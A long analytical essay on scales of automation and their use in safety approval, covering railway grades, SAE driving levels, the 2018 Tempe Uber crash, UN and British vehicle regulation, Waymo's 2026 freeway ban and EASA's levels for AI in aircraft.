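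Two industries tried levels and were disappointed. According to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines began with policies that defined levels of cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy. They found that pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, in combinations that can't be ranked in a single order. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a workshop on oil drilling in 2014, a speaker whose technical group had discussed levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody did. A show of hands at one workshop is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is stronger because they had trained pilots with the levels and used them in flight.

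Wickens (2017) defends levels in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about design. Endsley, another defender, treats the level as one of several choices, alongside which function to automate and when. On this more modest view, a level helps designers set out their options, even if they then have to test how people perform with each one.

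*Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the idea that a system is either automated or not, and never intended them as guidance for design. Burns (2018), in *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up*, agrees with Kaber's criticisms and asks for richer models, more complex laboratory work and field studies of people using automation.

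The two sides disagree less about safety approval than about design. Defenders of levels argue that they only organise the design options, while Jamieson and Skraaning argue that they are abstractions that predict poorly. On either view, a system's level is not evidence that its supervisor will recover from a failure. The two sides would still disagree about whether a higher degree of automation should make an assessor more suspicious. The laboratory results give some reason for suspicion, especially where the machine selects the actions, and acting on that suspicion requires only an extra test.

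### Testing a particular supervisor

Results vary a good deal even within one level of autonomy. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that supervising a partly automated car led to an unsuitable workload in some experiments and a workload similar to that of ordinary driving in others. Some experiments also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. Drivers can have very little time to notice a hazard, as in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018.

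The display is one likely reason for such differences. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran three simulator studies with licensed nuclear crews on the effect of making the automation's goals and activities directly visible (*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*). Two robots could have the same level on every function while one shows its operator each new plan and the other shows only a green light. Operators' training and competing tasks can also differ between robots at the same level.

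An assessor also has to consider how often the machine fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that one robot fails 20 times a year and its supervisor recovers from 95 per cent of the failures, which leaves one unrecovered failure a year. A more automated robot fails only twice a year, but its supervisor is out of practice and recovers from 60 per cent, which leaves 0.8. If the failures are equally harmful, the second robot is slightly safer. If its supervisor recovered from only 40 per cent, 1.2 would remain and the second robot would be slightly more dangerous. The more automated robot could therefore be the better choice even if the lumberjack effect is real.

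Measuring the recovery rate takes more trials than most experiments have. If eight crews face a failure and all eight recover, the true rate of missed failures could still be as high as 31 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). To show that crews miss no more than 5 per cent of failures, about 59 crews in a row would have to recover. An experiment that compares two levels of automation can find no difference between them even when recovery is poor at both.

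The trials should also recreate the conditions in which a supervisor will face a first failure. People often miss the first failure of a reliable system and do better on later ones because they have started to look for them. Every scenario in the Halden experiment included a stuck valve, so the crews had reason to expect one after the first. Some still did not find the right response, so the repetition had not made the task trivial. But a robot's supervisor may work for months before anything goes wrong, so a trial with fifty failures in one afternoon would be a poor test of how that person will react to the first.

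## Road vehicles and trains

Lille, in northern France, opened a metro line in 1983 whose trains run with nobody on board to supervise the automation, and many cities have opened similar lines since. Driverless cars began carrying paying passengers decades later, and regulators are still working out how to approve them. Trains and cars have similar-looking scales of automation, but the railway grades matter more in a safety approval, largely because trains run on tracks.

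### Grades of automation on urban railways

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines five grades of automation (GoA) for urban railways, from GoA 0 to GoA 4. For each grade, its standard IEC 62290-1 assigns each function of running a train to staff or to the system. The table below shows a simplified version of these assignments.

| Grade | Keeping trains apart | Starting and stopping | Watching the track | Doors and departure | Emergencies |
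|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| GoA 1 | System | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| GoA 2 | System | System | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| GoA 3 | System | System | System | Staff | Staff |
| GoA 4 | System | System | System | System | System, control-room staff or both |

At GoA 0 the driver drives by sight, as on a street tram. At GoA 1 the driver still controls the train, but signalling equipment keeps it away from other trains and partly supervises its speed. London's Victoria line has worked at roughly GoA 2 since 1968. The driver closes the doors and presses two buttons, and the train drives itself to the next station. At GoA 3 nobody has to sit at the front. On London's Docklands Light Railway, an attendant travels with the passengers, works the doors and can drive the train if the automation fails. At GoA 4 the train can run with no staff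 on board.

In the table, "System" means equipment must do the job. "Staff" means only that people are responsible for it. Equipment may still help, so a train that opens its doors automatically can still be GoA 2.

A single grade of automation (GoA) loses less information for trains than it does for most robots, because functions pass from staff to equipment in a fixed order. Anyone who knows that a line is GoA 3 can work out which functions staff still perform. The grades also cover emergencies, which the ten-level scale of 1978 did not. They are least precise at GoA 4, which doesn't specify how many people must be in the control room or how soon someone must reach a stranded train.

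The IEC's safety standard for driverless urban lines, IEC 62267 (2009), starts from the same table. It applies to GoA 3 and GoA 4 and covers only the measures needed to make up for the missing driver or attendant. Engineers can therefore compare two rows of it to list the duties that are no longer assigned to a person.

At GoA 2, the driver is responsible for watching the track and braking if a passenger falls from the platform. At GoA 4, another safeguard has to replace the driver. Line 14 of the Paris Metro has platform doors that open only when a train is in the station, whereas Vancouver's SkyTrain has relied on sensors that detect an intrusion on the track and stop approaching trains. IEC 62267 describes possible safeguards and leaves the choice to a hazard analysis of the particular line.

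A train's grade of automation doesn't determine the safety integrity level of each piece of equipment. On many automatic metros, one program drives the train while a separate protection system brakes if the train goes too fast or gets too close to another. Engineers usually give the protection system the strictest of the four integrity levels and the driving program a much lower one. If the driving program malfunctions, the train may stop in the wrong place, but the protection system still prevents a collision.

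### What the closed track contributes

IEC 62267 covers only lines with an exclusive guideway, which is track that other traffic doesn't share. This condition removes much of what makes driving difficult. The rails determine where the train goes, so the software controls only its speed. The signalling system tracks the positions of the other trains. Fences, tunnels and platform doors keep most people off the track. If something goes wrong, stopping is usually safe, although a train on fire in a tunnel should normally continue to the next station if it can.

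Removing the driver also takes away less protection on a metro than on a road. A train travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 250 metres to stop, which is farther than a driver can see in many curved tunnels, so the driver was never the main protection against collisions. A car at 50 km/h can brake to a stop in about 14 metres on a dry road, so an attentive driver can often avoid a person who steps out.

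Unattended trains can also run on less enclosed lines. The mining company Rio Tinto has operated driverless iron ore trains in Western Australia since 2018, on a railway that crosses public roads. Like unattended metro trains, these have no crew on board, but a safety argument for an enclosed metro wouldn't cover the road crossings.

### SAE's six levels for road vehicles

SAE International, an association of engineers, sets out the usual scale for cars, lorries and buses in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known by its number, J3016. The scale still runs from level 0 to level 5 in the new edition, published in September 2026, but the details below follow the 2021 edition.

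The scale uses three concepts. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the vehicle was designed for, such as motorways in dry weather or the mapped streets of one city. Fallback is what happens after a failure or when the vehicle leaves that domain. Either someone takes over the driving or the vehicle reaches a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

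| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

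A level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without help, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver may look away while the system is on, but must take over when it prompts them. The driver must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as broken suspension, even without a prompt. At level 4, the system handles the fallback as well, so passengers can sleep. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their operational design domain. A shuttle that circles one car park and a taxi that serves a whole city can both be level 4.

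J3016 also covers who has authority when a user asks to take over from the system. A level 3 system disengages immediately, while a level 4 system may delay, for example until the car has finished a manoeuvre.

SAE International intended J3016 to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and it imposes no requirements on vehicles. A higher level does not necessarily mean a better vehicle. Manufacturers assign the level according to what they intend the production feature to do, and nobody has to measure whether it succeeds. The same rule applies to prototypes, so a feature designed for level 4 is still classed as level 4 when a test driver supervises the whole journey.

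That rule makes sense for engineers, who need a name for what they are building, but it can mislead anyone who takes the number as describing the car on the road.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

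| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her; the software did not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Alternated between a stationary object and one moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
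| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Could no longer steer around her; began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) and was about 110 metres away when the radar detected the pedestrian. Within the braking limits that Uber had set, it could have stopped in less than 50 metres. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Two seconds before impact, roughly the last moment when braking could have stopped the car in time, it still predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

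Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could intervene. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would only slow the car gradually and warn the operator. In Tempe, the warning came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for the operator to act.

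The design therefore relied on the operator having already noticed the danger. She had been looking down for much of the trip and looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. It gave the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one in late 2017. Experiments on supervision had given good reason to expect that someone watching a mostly reliable system would lose concentration.

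Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other. When the preliminary findings came out in 2018, KQED reported this as the reason the car did not slow down. Later evidence supports a broader explanation, because Uber's software could have braked but misread the situation and then delayed braking. The disabled safeguard still mattered, since the car avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations of the crash that Volvo simulated with its braking switched on.

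Uber intended its system to be driverless, so J3016 classifies it as level 4. In practice the car depended on a person as much as a level 2 car does. In December 2016, Uber had tested cars in San Francisco without a permit for autonomous vehicles, arguing that it needed none because a person had to monitor the cars. California cancelled the registrations of 16 of them, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona. An assessor of a test vehicle has to examine the supervisor, the alerts and the backup braking in their current state, whatever level the company hopes to reach.

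### Handing over under UN Regulation 157

Lawmakers can use the SAE levels to decide which rules apply to a vehicle, which is one of J3016's stated purposes. California's rules on autonomous vehicles, for instance, apply to levels 3 to 5. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems cites the same three levels to explain when a driver may stop paying attention. Drivers who use assistance systems remain responsible for the car at all times.

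Once a vehicle falls within a law's scope, the law usually needs far more detail than the vehicle's level of autonomy provides. For example, UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, took effect in 2021 for cars travelling at up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. Later amendments allowed lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h.

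The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that writes these regulations, presented Regulation 157 as the first binding international rules for level 3. The regulation goes further than J3016 in saying what must happen when the driver doesn't respond:

- The car checks whether the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls.
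- When it needs the driver, it issues a transition demand and makes the warning more insistent if nothing happens.
- It keeps driving in the meantime. Unless there is a severe failure, it waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself.

At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in ten seconds, and at 130 km/h, 361 metres. It must be able to drive safely over that distance after requesting that the driver take over. J3016 doesn't require a level 3 system to stop the car if the driver ignores the request, so a vehicle could meet the description of level 3 and still fail the regulation. Regulators added the requirement to stop because some drivers will be asleep or ill when the car issues the request.

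### Britain's self-driving test

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, uses a two-part self-driving test instead of levels. The manufacturer must have designed the vehicle so that a feature allows it to travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally in the places and circumstances intended. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately.

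Uber's car fails this test. The designers' intention would satisfy the first part, but the car could not travel safely without someone watching. The Act requires both the intention and the ability, whereas J3016 relies on the intention alone.

Under the Act, someone who could take the controls while an authorised feature is driving may be a "user-in-charge". They are generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, but remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the vehicle issues a transition demand, the immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. Other vehicles can travel with no user-in-charge, in which case a licensed operator has duties relating to the journey.

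The legal roles make it fairly clear who must answer for a failure at each moment, but they are not evidence that the user will take over competently. The Act requires a statement of safety principles that aims for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, but it doesn't define "safely" with a number. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, explains that the government still has to produce secondary legislation and guidance for much of the scheme, and expects international standards to shape its technical requirements.

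### The UN rules of 2026

Two closely related international standards cover automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which UNECE's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026. Countries that belong to a 1998 agreement must consider it, but it takes effect only through their own laws. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a country may decline to incorporate the regulation if it tells the forum why.

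The other text is UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation becomes law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. It was therefore still a draft in law in early December 2026, although officials already referred to it by number. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the expected entry into force of the new rules at about a month after the June vote, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

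Neither text grades vehicles from level 3 to level 5. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the groundwork began in 2015 and a 2019 framework document covered SAE level 3 and above, but the finished rules divide features into two types. ADSF-1 features, which need a fallback user who can resume driving on request, roughly match level 3. ADSF-2 features, which need no fallback user, cover levels 4 and 5. The rules do not need to separate those two levels, because the manufacturer must describe the operational design domain in detail anyway, including places, road types, speed limits, weather and light.

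The requirements for safe driving are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and says it sets no numerical performance targets. Instead, a manufacturer must present a safety case, run an audited safety management system, combine simulation with track and road tests, and report on vehicle performance after approval. The rules depend more on these measures than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

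This approach suits a machine that will meet situations no test designer thought of, but it relies heavily on the judgement of the authority that reads the safety case. Britain has already identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessment, according to the October 2026 working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The forum may adopt a guidance document in March 2027, which should help authorities judge similar evidence consistently.

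The same papers show that countries are still negotiating who may take control. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, want the system to keep the car safe until a handover is complete. If the car starts to respond dangerously as the person takes over, the system could increase its control again. If the person still isn't properly engaged when the time for the handover runs out, the system would cancel it and bring the car to a safer state. With an ADSF-2 feature, the system would begin a handover only after judging that the person was available to drive. The group fears that people could read the current wording as requiring the system to hand over control whenever a user asks.

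These proposals would let the machine refuse its user in limited cases. There is a good argument for this when the user has just woken up, but it depends on the system recognising who is fit to drive. If it wrongly refused a capable driver, it would remove a safeguard.

Britain also wants clearer terms for the ways people help vehicles remotely. Its paper distinguishes switching a feature off, observing a fleet, giving a vehicle information while it continues to drive, and driving it remotely. A possible new requirement would specify what a vehicle must do if it expects remote help and none arrives. Two level 4 taxis could respond to that situation in completely different ways.

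### Waymo and the closed freeway

Sidley considers the United States unlikely to copy the UN text into its own law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which don't explicitly address driverless systems. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that the states have become the main authorities over how driverless vehicles operate on public roads.

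California's Department of Motor Vehicles used that power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also describes a video of a Waymo trying to get past a police traffic break, in which officers use their vehicles to hold back traffic behind them. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety".

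MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing. It lasts until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among the areas affected.

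The cars were at level 4 both before and after the order. J3016 divides the driving between a user and a system, and at level 4 the system does all of it. But people other than the user can also direct a car. A police officer can stop it, and a road crew can close a lane. Traffic law gives them this authority over human drivers and driverless cars alike. The six levels don't indicate whether a vehicle recognises instructions from police and road crews, or whether they can reach its operator.

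Under J3016, responding to cones and police cars is part of the driving task, so a car that drives into a closure isn't doing the whole task. This failure doesn't change the car's level, because the level follows from the designer's intention. Excluding roadworks from the operational design domain wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the car would still have to notice that it was approaching roadworks and find somewhere safe to go, which is harder on a freeway than on a city street.

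Regulators have begun to address these abilities separately. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed chapters on work zones, remote assistance and dealing with emergency responders. The public can comment until July 2027. A California law in effect since July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

Waymo says it will continue freeway testing with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Under J3016 these test cars are still level 4. The permit treats them differently from driverless cars because a person at the wheel can obey an officer whom the software has failed to recognise. Waymo then needs evidence that its specialists stay attentive, the safeguard that failed in Tempe.

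## Aircraft: European levels defined by human authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment for the EU. Its scale grades AI systems by how much authority the user keeps, a factor that the scales for cars and spacecraft mostly leave out. The user might be a pilot, an air traffic controller or someone supervising drones from the ground.

The three main levels come from EASA's AI roadmap of May 2023. The latest final guidance is Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), which divides each level in two. In it, EASA defines authority as the ability of the person or the machine to make decisions without needing the other's approval.

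| Level | EASA's name | What the AI system does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Helps to choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically under a person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under a person's supervision | Partial |
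| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, with a person as a safeguard | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no person involved | Not applicable |

EASA took the order of the levels from the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues, but it gives each system a single level instead of a profile. A system with several abilities gets the highest level among them, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. EASA warns against splitting a system into very small functions before assigning a level, because some of these functions are not meant to be overseen and would raise the level misleadingly.

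An aircraft system's AI level is also fixed. It is set by the system's most independent mode and stays the same while the crew are using a simpler one, whereas ERGO's operators could switch their rover between E1 and E4. A fixed level helps an assessor, because the evidence has to cover the most independent mode, but it doesn't show who is in charge at a given moment of a flight.

The levels in Issue 02 apply only to systems that use machine learning. Garmin's Autoland, already in service on some small aircraft, chooses an airport and lands the aircraft there if the pilot is incapacitated. Software that did this entirely by fixed rules would have no AI level, no matter how many decisions it made.

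In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a level 0 for AI that only handles data behind the scenes, where users don't deal with it directly and its output doesn't feed into any decision.

### Cooperation and collaboration

At level 2A, cooperation, the software helps a person reach their own goal. The designers fix in advance which tasks the software does, and the software reports what it has decided or done. At level 2B, collaboration, the person and the software work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they work.

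In EASA's example of collaboration, the software manages the aircraft's speed during a descent, using the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. A task can pass from one to the other during the flight, but it never belongs to both at once. The designers still fix the full set of tasks that the software may take on, so a system built to manage altitude can't take over the radios.

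Collaboration needs much more communication, because the pilot and the software must each keep track of how the other interprets the situation. It also gives an assessor more to test. At 2A, engineers can check one division of tasks for each phase of flight, but at 2B they also have to check the handovers, including those in which the pilot could leave the throttles to the software while the software leaves them to the pilot.

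### One diversion at six levels

Suppose an airliner over the Bay of Biscay must divert because a passenger is seriously ill, and Bordeaux, Nantes and Santander are all within reach. EASA requires a system to explain its results to its user with suitable detail and timing. The last column below shows how that requirement would apply in this case.

| Level | Who picks the airport | Who can override | What the crew need to know |
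|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The crew, using the software's forecasts of weather and remaining fuel | The crew can ignore the forecasts | How old the data are and how uncertain the forecasts |
| 1B | The crew, from a ranked list or a single suggestion | The crew can reject the suggestion | Why one airport ranks first and which ones the software left out |
| 2A | The crew, or the software under their direction; the software then flies the new route | The crew, at every decision and action | Each choice and action as it happens |
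| 2B | The crew or the software, depending on who has the task | The crew, at every action | Who has which task, and how the software sees the situation |
| 3A | The software | A supervisor, perhaps on the ground, after an alert | The reason for the alert and the options left, early enough to act |
| 3B | The software | Nobody during the flight | There is no crew to inform, but air traffic control needs the new route and investigators need a record |

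Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, on show at EASA's AI conference in September 2026, would probably fit level 1B. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker.

At Level 2A, either the crew choose Nantes and the software carries out the diversion, or the software chooses Nantes and turns the aircraft unless the crew object. EASA gives an example of each arrangement: software that configures the aircraft for an approach after the pilot has decided on it, and software that decides to continue an automatic landing, which the pilot can break off. The 1978 scale put approval at level 5 and veto at level 6. If the crew are busy with the passenger, the first arrangement keeps the aircraft flying towards its original destination, while the second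 may take it to an airport that nobody has checked. Either outcome could be the less safe one, so an assessor has to find out which arrangement a 2A system uses.

The border between 1B and 2A is also unclear in places. EASA writes in one passage that the person carries out all the actions at level 1, and in another that a system may carry out some of them automatically and stay at level 1. A system that recommends diversions and loads the accepted route into the flight computer could therefore be 1B or 2A, and EASA's rule for doubtful cases places it at 2A.

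### How EASA divides the top level

EASA originally divided level 3 by whether a person could override the system. According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, a person supervised a 3A system and could override it when safety or security required, but nobody could override a 3B system. Guillaume Soudain, who leads EASA's AI programme, told the magazine that a 3B system would need extremely powerful safety and security analyses and an ethical assessment, and that people would still fully oversee its design.

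In Issue 02, the border between 3A and 3B depends on whether an end user is present in the operation. EASA calls this rule provisional. The two versions usually give the same result, but an aircraft whose supervisor could watch it but not command it would be 3B under the older wording and perhaps 3A under the newer one.

EASA published a draft of Issue 03 in June 2026. A blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two kinds of oversight for aircraft in the draft. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human. EASA wants both to satisfy the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI.

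Remote oversight depends on a reliable alert. If the diversion software wrongly predicts that the fog at Nantes will clear, that prediction will not trigger an alert, so the alert should come from equipment that can detect the mistake independently. A delegated overseer should also be independent, because one trained on the same weather records as the diversion software may well make the same mistake.

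The number of aircraft per supervisor also matters. EASA's example of 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. A storm that closes an airport could force ten aircraft to divert within the same minute. If the supervisor needs two minutes for each, the tenth waits 18 minutes. The fleet would be at level 3A whether the supervisor had two aircraft or ten.

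### How the level combines with criticality

EASA assigns development assurance levels separately from AI levels. Like ECSS's criticality categories, development assurance levels depend on how severe a failure would be. On airliners, a function normally gets level A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor. The level sets how rigorously the developers must work. EASA does not assign a failure probability to conventional software, though it does to the hardware that runs it.

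Both grades then shape the evidence. Every applicant has to describe the system's users and tasks, the conditions it was designed for and what happens when it works badly, and has to assess safety, security and ethics in full. The depth of the remaining work depends on the AI level and the assurance level together. It includes:

- learning assurance, which means showing that the training data were correct and representative and that the model copes with data it has not seen
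- human factors, such as explanations for the crew and the handling of errors
- measures against the risk that remains if nobody can fully explain the model's behaviour

A higher AI level mostly adds requirements about the relationship between the person and the machine. A level 2B system, for example, must be shown to be able to communicate and adjust the division of tasks. Ethical requirements also increase. In Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, some apply from level 1 upwards and others only from level 2.

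The assurance level can rule a system out. For now, EASA will accept models trained on labelled examples only if the AI part contains nothing at assurance level A or B. For models that find patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. With conventional equipment, developers can sometimes lower an item's assurance level by adding an independent backup, but EASA does not allow this for items inside the AI part.

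A system with a low AI level is still subject to these limits. One of EASA's test cases, a landing aid from the company Daedalean, finds the runway in camera images and guides the pilot towards it. AIN (2024) reports that it is at level 1A, although pilots would use it in a critical phase of flight. The comparison below uses illustrative severities for a similar landing aid and an invented system that adjusts the cabin temperature.

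| | Landing guidance display | Cabin temperature control |
|---|---|---|
| AI level | 1A | 2A |
| What the AI does | Shows the pilot where the runway is | Changes the temperature by itself; the crew can override it |
| Worst credible failure | Shows the runway in the wrong place when the pilot can't see it | Makes the cabin uncomfortable and gives the crew a little extra work |
| Severity | Hazardous or catastrophic | Minor |
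| Assurance level | B or A | D |
| Within EASA's initial limits? | No | Yes |

EASA would reject the system with the lower AI level but could accept the one with the higher level. The severity of a landing aid failure also depends on the conditions in which pilots may use the aid. In clear daylight the pilot can see that the guidance is wrong, so the severity might fall to major and the assurance level to C, a level EASA would consider. A blank display would also be less dangerous than a misleading one, since the pilot would know to climb away and try again.

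EASA also writes in its conference paper that the assurance effort should match both the risk and how far people rely on the system. It applies this to tools that approved organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs qualification if people use the output in safety-related work without such a check. For example, if two airlines use the same software to plan diversions, only the one whose staff recalculate the fuel themselves might be able to use it unqualified.

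According to mefby, the draft of Issue 03 would allow a one-step reduction in the assurance level required of an AI function that demonstrably makes flying safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. This would correct a bias in traditional assessments, which count the accidents that a warning system might cause but not those it prevents. It would also make the evidence of benefit critical to safety, because overestimating the benefit would lead directly to less rigorous development.

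### The rules in late 2026

The AI levels are not yet part of binding aviation rules, but EASA can already refer to its concept papers when it sets the conditions for a particular certification project. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to be for software that warns pilots of a runway overrun, followed by software that detects other aircraft. Both mainly give the crew information and warnings.

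EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The rules cover only AI that learns from data, at levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The public could comment until March 2026. Ryan reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, is to apply the general requirements to individual fields such as aerodromes.

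Rulemaking for level 3 is further behind. The draft of Issue 03 is the first to explore level 3 in any detail, and EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August. A manufacturer of a level 2 diversion system therefore has proposed rules to design against, while a manufacturer of a level 3 system has only draft guidance. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or a 3B system before 2050. The proposal does not set these forecasts as limits.

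The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raises the strongest objection in the same article. It wants people to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that grant AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical uses. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and considers software that nobody can understand or trace unsuitable for such uses.

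EASA has not yet given its formal answers, but its statements to Halldale and its concept paper indicate its position. The two sides largely agree on standards. EASA wants a system with AI to carry no more risk than a conventional equivalent, and it forbids safety-related AI to keep learning in service. The proposed credit for safety benefits may still reopen the argument over standards, because conventional systems get no such credit.

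EASA and the pilots disagree more about software that nobody can fully explain. EASA asks for explanations that let operators understand a system's limits and step in safely. It accepts that developers may not always be able to explain how the software works, and in that case wants them to reduce the remaining risk by other means. The pilots would rather keep such software out of safety-critical systems.

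The disagreement over authority is more basic. EASA classifies systems by how much authority they have, so its scheme has to allow them some. The pilots' position would rule out 2B and everything above it, as well as any 2A system that chooses an action itself. Their argument is most persuasive at 2B, where the person has only partial authority but, under EASA's guidance, remains accountable for the operation. A captain could have to answer for a diversion that the software chose while the captain was doing something else. EASA expects the current accountability rules to work unchanged at level 2 and to need special attention only at level 3, which seems optimistic for 2B.

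### When there is no time to override

At level 2, EASA requires that the crew be able to intervene at any time. How long they have depends on the function. An airliner on a normal approach descends at about 3.8 metres per second. If the software continues an automatic landing past a height of 60 metres, the pilot has about 16 seconds from that point to intervene before touchdown. At 30 metres the pilot has about 8 seconds, and needs some of that time to notice the problem and wait for the engines to respond.

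A diversion seems to allow much more time, but the choice can expire without any warning. Suppose that the airliner has fuel for 60 minutes beyond its required reserve, and the software turns it towards Nantes. The crew would prefer an airport 50 minutes away in the opposite direction. After t minutes they have 60 − t minutes of fuel left and are 50 + t minutes from that airport. They can still reach it only if

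50 + t ≤ 60 − t, which means t ≤ 5.

After five minutes the crew still have full authority over the route, but they can no longer reach their preferred airport. A useful display would show them that deadline as soon as the aircraft turned.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of a failed assumption about human override. Its conventional flight control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Pilots could stop it with a pair of switches, and Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that they would react within seconds. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, crews facing several warnings at once did not regain control, and 346 people died.

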